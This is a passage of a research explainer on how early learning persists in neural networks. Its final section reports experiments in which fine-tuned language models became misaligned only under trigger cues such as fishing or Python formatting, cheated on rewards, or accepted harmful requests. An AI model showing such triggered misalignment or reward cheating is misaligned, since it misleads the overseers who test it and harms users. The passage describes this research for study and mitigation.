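The mode takes 0.5τ to halve from a strength of 1, but 49.5τ to reach 0.01 and 499.5τ to reach 0.001. Unlearning slows as the weights shrink, for the same reason that learning starts slowly. A one-layer network doesn't slow in this way and reaches 0.01 after 4.6τ, while a three-layer network takes about 116τ.

A mode with a strength of 0.01 barely affects the output, but the network can relearn it faster if the pattern becomes useful again. If the mode's singular value is 1, the network takes 2.3τ to relearn it to half its full strength, compared with 3.5τ when it first learned the mode from a strength of 0.001.

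Strong and weak modes leave traces of about the same size. After 49.5τ, the living-thing mode, which started at 1.32, and the bird-versus-fish mode, which started at 0.50, are both at about 0.01. Persistence depends much more on how often the new data contradict the mode. If the variance of its input pattern falls to a fraction $\kappa$ of its former value, unlearning takes $1/\kappa$ times as long, so at 1% of the former variance the mode takes 4,950τ to reach 0.01. If the pattern never occurs, the gradient is zero and the mode keeps its full strength. A broad pattern can therefore be unlearned faster than a narrow one, because more of the new examples are likely to involve it.

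A penalty on large weights removes old modes faster. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, an old mode's strength falls from 1 to 0.01 in 11.5τ if its inputs still occur, and in 23τ even if they don't.

### Reversed answers

If the correct output changes sign instead, as with the two mislabeled fish, a perfectly balanced network stalls at the saddle at zero. Real networks escape because their layers are never exactly balanced. If the squared weights differ by a constant $k = c^2 - d^2$, the mode passes through zero at a speed of $|k|s/\tau$. For $s = 1$, the mode takes about $\tau\ln(2.8/|k|)$ to go from −1 to 0.5, which is 5.6τ if $k$ is 0.01 and 14.9τ if it is one millionth. *From Lazy to Rich* gives exact solutions for reversal in whole networks with such a uniform imbalance.

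Early learning can also make a reversal easier, because old features can persist and help even when the old answer is wrong. Psychologists have found that animals which keep practicing a task after mastering it often adapt faster when the experimenters reverse it. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) explains this by continued improvement in the animals' internal features, which a new readout can then use. The linear network also reverses quickly if only its second layer changes. With the first-layer weight fixed at 1, the mode goes from −1 to 0.5 in 1.4τ without encountering a saddle.

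### Critical periods

A kitten can permanently lose vision in an eye that is covered early in life, while covering the eye later does little harm. Biologists usually attribute such critical periods to chemical changes in the aging brain. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found similar periods in image classifiers, which don't age. They blurred all the training images for the first part of training, then trained for another 160 passes on sharp images. If they removed the blur later than about the 40th to 60th pass, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. A 40-pass blur did the most damage when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began after the period of rapid learning.

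Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting harm, although both changes affected every example. Early learning therefore isn't hard to undo just because it applies broadly. The lasting damage came from a change to the low-level features that later layers depend on. Blurring the images did more harm than replacing them with random noise. A blurred image still contains coarse shapes, so the network can learn to classify by those alone, without learning to detect fine detail.

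The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, with Adam and in a fully connected network, and it was stronger in deeper networks. But these experiments couldn't identify the cause, since nonlinear networks have many parts that could fail. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed most of those parts. They gave a linear network two parallel pathways, A and B, like two eyes, and temporarily stopped B from learning. When they blocked B at the start, A learned all the modes. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only the modes that the network hadn't learned yet, and blocking it at the end had a negligible effect.

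As in the pathway race, both pathways respond to the same remaining error, here $s - a_A - a_B$, so neither changes once their strengths add up to $s$. For two-layer pathways that both start at 0.001, blocking B for 2τ gives it these final shares:

| Time of the block | B's share of a mode with $s = 1$ | B's share of a mode with $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2τ | 2% | 12% |
| 6τ to 8τ | 50% | 37% |
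| No block | 50% | 50% |

Each mode has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that mode. Broad modes are often the strong ones, so the pathway that carries them is usually fixed early. Only this division of work between the pathways is permanent, and the network as a whole computes the same function however the work is divided.

Kleinman and colleagues found lasting errors in the matrix-completion task that Arora and colleagues had used. The networks trained first on a ten-mode matrix, then on a five-mode one, with 2,000 entries visible each time. After long training on the first matrix, a three-layer network failed to find the simple five-mode solution and reconstructed the hidden entries worse. This didn't happen when the first matrix had only two or five modes, or when 3,000 or more entries were visible. Training doesn't remove structure left over from the first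 matrix when few entries are visible, because that structure causes no training error until more entries conflict with it.

### A forgotten first language

The slow decline of a mode would predict savings in relearning, and such savings also occur in a large nonlinear network. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models with 109 million parameters on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. When a model moved from German to French, its accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9%, almost the same as with randomly shuffled recordings. It eventually reached 93.6% in French, against 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

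When training returned to German, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had moved from English to French, so most of the advantage came from learning German rather than from learning just any earlier language. The traces of German were mainly in the first four of twelve layers, which process sounds before the model identifies them as speech units. Replacing those layers with the French-only model's removed more of the advantage than replacing any others.

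Plantinga and colleagues suggest that these layers resist change because so much else builds on them. The layers are broad in the sense that every word passes through them, but this breadth comes from their position in the network, not from the number of examples behind a mode. More German training didn't always leave a stronger trace. On average across the language pairs, the trace peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then slowly weakened.

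An earlier study, *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025), found no clear critical period in speech models. It varied when training on the second language began and when training on the first ended, then tested how well the models distinguished speech sounds. Models that started the second language later tended to perform better on it. This is compatible with the findings of Plantinga and colleagues, whose models also learned their second language normally and showed traces of German only in their internal activity and in relearning.

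### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a bad start could damage the network or lead it to collect data that teach it little. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two effects. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. In one test, they let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

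In another test, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates per step instead of one. The researchers gave its stored experience to a freshly initialized copy, which quickly learned to run well. The failing agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. This improved typical scores by about 26% on a set of Atari games, where they reset only the last layer, and by 31% to 34% with two algorithms for controlling simulated robots. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Performance was much worse when they also erased the stored experience.

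Early structure can persist without being broad. An agent that trains 100,000 times on 100 data points probably memorizes their peculiarities. Nikishin and colleagues also used temporal-difference learning, which may favor narrow structure early on. In this method, the network estimates future reward and adjusts each estimate to agree with its own estimate a moment later. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) analyzed a version that stores a separate estimate for every situation. Each component of the estimates approaches its correct value at a rate of $1-\gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next moment's estimate, and $\lambda$ is 1 for a component that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the flipping component converges 199 times as fast as the constant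 one.

This is nearly the reverse of learning shared structure first. Neural networks' preference for smooth functions works against this effect, but Lyle and colleagues found that networks still generalized less between situations after temporal-difference training than after policy-gradient training. Findings about primacy bias therefore may not apply directly to language models trained with policy gradients. Researchers have also moved away from early overfitting as the explanation for primacy bias. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that more recent work points to measurable changes such as inactive units, growing weights and less varied internal features.

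### Loss of plasticity

Those changes can make a network worse at learning anything new, whatever it learned first. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

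Networks can lose plasticity even when the task doesn't change. A simulated ant learning to walk on an unchanging floor improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Two things helped: a penalty on large weights, and continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights. Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting, which is poor performance on *old* examples. Loss of plasticity also differs from the critical periods in linear networks, which *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes to a winner-take-all contest that the experimenters set up by impairing one pathway.

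So far, the effect has been much milder in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages helped most models, by more than 1.5% in the largest. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly.

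The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, though that is an extrapolation from models less than a third as large. Three small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation.

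No internal measurement reliably tracked the decline. Weights grew and units became inactive in some models but not in others. In continual learning more generally, Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails, the loss becomes almost flat in most directions at the start of a new task, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

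Resetting all of a language model's weights is a poor remedy for lost plasticity. In the tests in *FIRE* (2026), models restarted from random weights did worse than models that had lost some plasticity but kept their knowledge, so much of what a language model learns early is worth keeping.

### Pretraining in the wrong order

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, looked for primacy bias in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The models trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. At every size, the models that hadn't started with English ended with a higher loss on English. But they had also trained on only about half as much English, so the comparison can't separate a lasting effect of the early data from the effect of less English training.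 The proposed remedy, which replaces 30% of updates throughout training with updates on a small sample of English, lowered the final loss. But it also added English to the first half, so this result has the same problem.

Their smaller experiment is more convincing. They trained simple image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then for much longer on pictures with mostly correct labels, until accuracy stopped improving. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. In wide enough networks the gap almost disappeared, and the units most active on the random labels overlapped less with those most active on the final task. Random labels have no broad structure, so here too the early learning that reduced accuracy was narrow.

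### Goals that survive a second stage

In these experiments, early learning mostly affected how well a network performed later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether early learning affects what an agent pursues. The agents saw a maze as an image and were rewarded for reaching an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and had one fixed goal. The main analysis covers 12 agents trained in one stage and 96 trained in two. Another 190 agents also trained with unrewarded objects in the maze, for a total of 298.

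After training each agent, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a color and two shapes that had never been goals. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

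On average, the preferences that agents learned in the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape responded to training on a red cross mainly by valuing red more. It cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

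Brown and Young explain this with a small model. Let $\phi$ list the features of the current goal, $w$ the agent's underlying values and $S$ how strongly each feature affects learning. The agent values the goal at $\phi\cdot Sw$, and training changes $w$ until this reaches a fixed target $v^*$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot Sw}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

Training thus adds only as much value as is still missing and divides it among the features present. If all features are equally noticeable, the agent starts with no preferences and $v^* = 1$, the results are:

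| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

After the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.5 to the agent, so the cross shape gets only half of the remaining 0.5. Reversing the order reverses the values of the two shapes. If the goals share no features, the order makes no difference. Brown and Young likewise saw strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

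In the real agents, some features were much more noticeable than others. Shape usually mattered more than color, crosses mattered most, and black, the color of the maze walls, mattered least. After being fitted to these differences, the model predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut cases. A version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. The agents' preferences therefore depended mostly on which goals had appeared in training and only slightly on their order.

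The persistence result comes from agents whose second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. No blue diamond appeared without a reward, so training never discouraged the old preference. This matches the linear network whose old input pattern never recurs. The result shows that agents can keep values they don't use, but not that those values would survive training against them. Each agent was also trained only once, with one type of network and algorithm, and no pipeline had more than two stages.

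### Telling the effects apart

Slow unlearning, lost plasticity, the effect of early data on learning from later data, and the suppression of one feature by another can all make early learning appear to persist. They require different tests and depend to different degrees on how broadly the learned structure is shared.

| Effect | Test | Role of breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow unlearning | Add data that contradict the old pattern and see whether it fades | Broad patterns may fade sooner, because more data contradict them |
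| Lost plasticity | Train the old network and a fresh one on an unrelated task | None needed |
| Early data shaping later data | Give a fresh network the data that the old one collected | A broad habit can affect the data on more tasks |
| One feature suppressing another | Remove the old feature from the new examples and see whether the network learns the new one | A broad feature can suppress others on more examples |

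Nikishin and colleagues' data-swapping test ruled out poor data as the main problem for their robot. The result could differ for language models, in which early successes can crowd out alternatives, as in the toy models of reward. If a model stops trying an approach, even a fresh copy couldn't learn that approach from the data the original then collects. A habit that the model uses on every task would have this effect on every task, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

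Suppression has the clearest link to shared structure, because an old feature can reduce the error on a new task only if the new task also contains that feature. In the maze experiments, red inhibited the learning of a new shape only when both goals were red. Similarly, a tendency that already earns most of the reward on many tasks could leave little for a more specific tendency to gain on each task. The older tendency would then persist because it is still useful, but it would lose this protection on any task where it stopped earning reward.

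## Whether broad behavior later becomes specific to context

A tendency that earns reward on most tasks can still be wrong on a few. Updates from those few tasks act to weaken it, but updates from all the tasks where it is right reinforce it in the same weights. A small calculation shows how these opposing effects combine.

### Ninety-five contexts and five exceptions

Suppose that an action is right in 95 contexts, where the correct output is +1, and wrong in five, where it is −1. The input for each context has one component common to all the contexts and one component of its own, both of size 1. A one-layer linear model puts a weight $w_0$ on the common component and a weight $w_i$ on the component specific to context $i$, so its output is

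$$\hat{y}_i = w_0 + w_i.$$

All the weights start at zero. Every context contributes to the gradient for $w_0$, while only one contributes to the gradient for each $w_i$.

To find the speeds, count how much the inputs overlap, as with the properties of the canary and the salmon. Each input has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with every other input. The matrix of overlaps has an eigenvalue of 101 for the pattern that gives every context the same answer, and an eigenvalue of 1 for any pattern that averages to zero across contexts. In a one-layer model these eigenvalues set the learning speeds, so the shared direction is learned 101 times as fast as the rest. The average correct answer is $(95-5)/100 = 0.9$, which gives

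$$\hat{y}_i(t) = 0.9\left(1-e^{-1.01t/\tau}\right) + (y_i-0.9)\left(1-e^{-0.01t/\tau}\right).$$

The first term, the shared response, reaches half its value at 0.69τ. By about 4τ, the ordinary contexts are at +0.89 and the exceptions are at +0.81, which is the wrong sign. The exceptions don't cross zero until 64τ, about 94 times as long as the shared response took to reach half its value.

The model gets worse on the five exceptions because answering 0.9 everywhere cuts the total squared error from 100 to 19. The exceptions account for 18 of the remaining 19.

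The network eventually learns the right output for every context, but the broad tendency remains. The common weight ends at 0.89, and each exception overrides it with a weight of −1.89 on its own component. A new context's own component is untrained, so that context still gets +0.89. Jarvis and colleagues note that when pathways in a ReLU network similarly cancel each other's errors, the errors return if anything upsets the balance.

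Without the common component, each context learns separately and there is no broad phase. The exceptions move straight from 0 toward −1, reaching −0.5 at 69τ instead of 134τ. With a common component of size $c$, an exception's output initially changes at a rate proportional to $90c^2 - 1$, so the exceptions start out in the wrong direction only if $c$ is above about 0.105.

Overlapping inputs cause the overgeneralization in this example, and depth isn't required. The one-layer network that never predicted flying salmon had inputs that didn't overlap. Depth can also cause temporary mistakes of the same kind, even when the inputs are completely separate.

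### Networks and people that begin with the average

The model's early answer, 0.9 for everything, is the best it can give while ignoring the differences between contexts. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) looked for an early phase of giving this kind of answer in linear networks, convolutional networks and people. The task had eight items with labels at three levels, from broad to specific. The linear networks received a separate input for each item, the convolutional networks saw handwritten digits, and the people learned over three days which plants belonged to which planets.

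Early in training, the convolutional networks and the linear networks with bias terms changed their outputs in the same way for every item, and the outputs approached the average of the correct answers. People's early mistakes suggested a similar pattern. They chose the broadest labels too often, including for planets where those labels were wrong, as if they knew how common each label was but not which planets it applied to. A second group of participants made the same mistakes.

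Bias terms matter because they act like an extra input that is 1 for every example, which gives all examples a common component. Linear networks without them skipped the average-answer phase on this task. Convolutional networks without them still went through it when trained on ordinary digits, because images of different digits overlap. When Rubruck and colleagues removed the overlap between classes by placing each digit class in its own region of a larger image, the phase disappeared. This change is close to deleting the common component from the 95-to-5 example, and its effect is better evidence for the mechanism than the resemblance between people and networks.

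The human results don't show where the overlap comes from. People may represent all the planets similarly, or they may have a general readiness to learn how often each response is correct. One-layer networks also had an early bias. It was briefer than the bias in deeper networks and looked more like the human pattern, though the comparison is only qualitative.

### What correction requires

Small changes to the example show what has to be true for the exceptions to come right.

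| Change to the example | When the exceptions cross zero |
|---|---|
| None | 64τ |
| Each exception appears a tenth as often, or its errors count a tenth as much | about 650τ |
| The components specific to each context have size 0.1 | about 6,400τ |
| The exceptions also share a cue of size 1 | about 12τ |
| The exceptions never appear, or nothing distinguishes them | never |

So the broad response becomes specific to context only if the exceptions appear in training, the loss penalizes the wrong answer on them, the input distinguishes them from ordinary contexts, and training lasts long enough. If the exceptions never appear, for instance, the model ends up giving them +0.99. If they appear but look exactly like ordinary contexts, the best available answer for both is +0.9, and more training won't help.

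The shared cue also affects contexts the model has never trained on. If all five exceptions mention a strict budget, for example, the model puts a weight of about −1.64 on that cue, so a new context with a strict budget gets −0.67. A new exception without the cue gets +0.97. Whether correction carries over to new situations therefore depends on whether the exceptions share a feature the model can detect, and whether that feature is the right one.

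Learning from reward also requires the model to try the better action. The broad phase makes that action rarer in the contexts where it is needed, and rare actions become common only slowly under reward.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied how often exceptions appeared in training. Their agent, a mouse in a maze, earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the agent kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless such mazes made up around 10% of training. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. Training for much longer in this second environment helped only slightly.

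They also proved that training can fail to teach exceptions when they are rare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then a policy that always follows the simpler goal can already be good enough when exceptions make up no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training. This failure also occurred in the experiments.

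Choosing the training mazes differently can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. When exceptions made up 1% of the original mazes, all of these methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese. But in a harder environment with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training. It estimated the best achievable reward from the agent's own attempts, and the agent seldom did well on the exceptions by chance, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve. All the methods also depend on the reward being reliable on the exceptions, which a developer may not be able to guarantee for rare cases.

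The agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* faced a simplified version of this task, without inner walls. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the agent never learned to seek it elsewhere. If the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, no corner-seeking stage appeared. The agent also skipped that stage when the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes and delay reduced its reward only slightly. It then went directly from moving blindly up and left to seeking the cheese. An agent can therefore learn the right goal without first learning a broad but wrong one.

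The paper explains the stages as a trade-off between reward and complexity. Its theory concerns an idealized learner that weighs all possible policies against the $n$ episodes it has seen. Such a learner abandons a simple policy for a better but more complex one at roughly

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G},$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\delta G$ is the difference in average reward. The measured complexity was about 28 for the blind policy, 126 for the corner-seeking one and 329 for the cheese-seeking one. For a complexity difference of 200, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes if the simple policy loses 0.1 in average reward, and after about 250,000 if it loses 0.01. Rare exceptions cost little on average, so the simple policy can last a long time.

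The paper applies the same reasoning to instrumental convergence. Gathering resources might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for every environment, so training could favor it even where a tailored policy would get more reward. The experiments don't test this conjecture, and nobody has established how closely gradient descent follows the idealized learner. The 95-to-5 model can also explain the delay without any measure of complexity.

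A small number of informative exceptions may trigger the switch. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed a few starting positions from training. In these positions, the cheese was right next to the corner, and the mouse started along the wall that leads to the corner from the other side. Without them, 67% of runs reached the cheese-seeking stage, compared with 91% of normal runs and 89% when the researchers removed mirror-image positions instead. One plausible reason is that a corner-seeking mouse ends up one step from the cheese in these episodes, so it can find the cheese with a single stray move.

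Agents that reached the final stage seemed at first to process the old, easy positions differently from the newly learned ones. This difference shrank with further training, even though behavior hardly changed. But another test, which measured how much it took to push the agent off course, showed no matching decline. It is therefore unclear whether the agents ended up with one method or with two that only look more alike.

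### Tasks that depend on context in people and networks

In the mouse's task, the cheese is always the right goal. Other tasks require opposite responses to the same thing in different contexts, so no single rule can be right. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, had 32 people decide whether to plant pictured trees. In one context only the density of the branches mattered, and in the other only the density of the leaves. Accuracy rose from 64% to 88% with training. People improved mostly by placing the boundary between good and bad trees more accurately, and the average error in its angle fell from 27 to 7 degrees. After training, a model with a separate boundary for each context described people's choices much better than a model with one boundary for both.

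Networks learned a simplified version of the task whether their starting weights were large or small. Those with large starting weights, called lazy networks, learned up to ten times faster. In the rich networks, which started with small weights, the hidden units largely suppressed the irrelevant feature in each context, and the two relevant features lay along perpendicular directions. The rich networks were also more robust to noisy inputs, and they kept full accuracy with three of the six main components of their hidden activity, while the lazy networks needed eight of nine.

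Networks therefore don't need small starting weights to learn behavior that fits its context, and such weights can slow that learning. They affect how the network represents the distinction and how robust that representation is. Brain scans of the participants matched the rich networks more closely in several frontal and parietal regions. But these scans and networks were compared after training, so they don't show that either the people or the networks began with a single shared rule.

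People also differ in how readily they separate tasks. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* divides learners into "lumpers" and "splitters" and models the two groups with rich and lazy networks. Lumping similar tasks helps when the old rule applies to the new task and interferes when it doesn't, so this tendency can speed up general learning but delay learning the exceptions.

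### Narrow or merely conditional in language models

When a broad trait stops appearing in some contexts, the model may have lost it or may have learned when not to show it. The 95-to-5 model keeps the trait, since its common weight stays near 0.89, and learns when not to show it. Work on fine-tuned language models suggests that they often do the same.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a remark about being bored on a trip was changed from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The misalignment still spread beyond recipes, but the harmless recipes had tied it to fish and the sea, as the shared cue does in the worked example.

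Insecure code gave a stronger result. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. When Dubiński and colleagues trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the Python format still brought out misaligned answers, but only in 0.41% of cases. Training on helpful conversations afterward thus removed most of the misalignment, even in the context that triggered it, while mixing them in from the start left far more of it in place.

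Models can pick up cues that a developer would not notice. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that leading models tie some behaviors to incidental features of a prompt, such as rejecting true facts when a question has a particular format. They attribute this to training data that arrives in separate chunks, each with its own style. Response length can also be such a cue. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With length controlled, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

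How far a trait spreads also depends on the context in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how much more often the behavior appeared under the training prompt than under others. Behaviors stayed narrower when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. In the terms of the worked example, a prompt close to the default has a larger common component.

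Instructions could only partly override a change to the model's default behavior. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with no system prompt to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. Telling it to refuse lowered acceptance to 26%, whereas the original model accepted none. Earlier training under the default prompt also made behaviors the model later learned under other prompts spread more widely, so further training can broaden a trait as well as narrow it.

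Zhao and colleagues succeeded by explicitly penalizing changes in how the model responded under a reference prompt. This supplies the contrasting contexts that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating on the reward from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

The clearest evidence about timing runs against the order in the 95-to-5 example. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints saved throughout training. Only two models became broadly misaligned in both of their runs, and three more did so in one. In those seven runs, the narrow skill came first, and the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before further training made it broadly misaligned.

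A broad shift could have come earlier but been too small to detect statistically. These models also start with a strong general habit of behaving well, which may take time to overcome, while the worked example starts from zero. Still, the result shows that a broad trait doesn't have to appear early. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) likewise found that constraining certain internal features prevented broad misalignment during one pass through the data, but that the misalignment returned when training continued for several more passes. Training on insecure code alone includes no context in which the bad behavior is wrong, so even long training lacks the exceptions that would push the trait to become specific to context.
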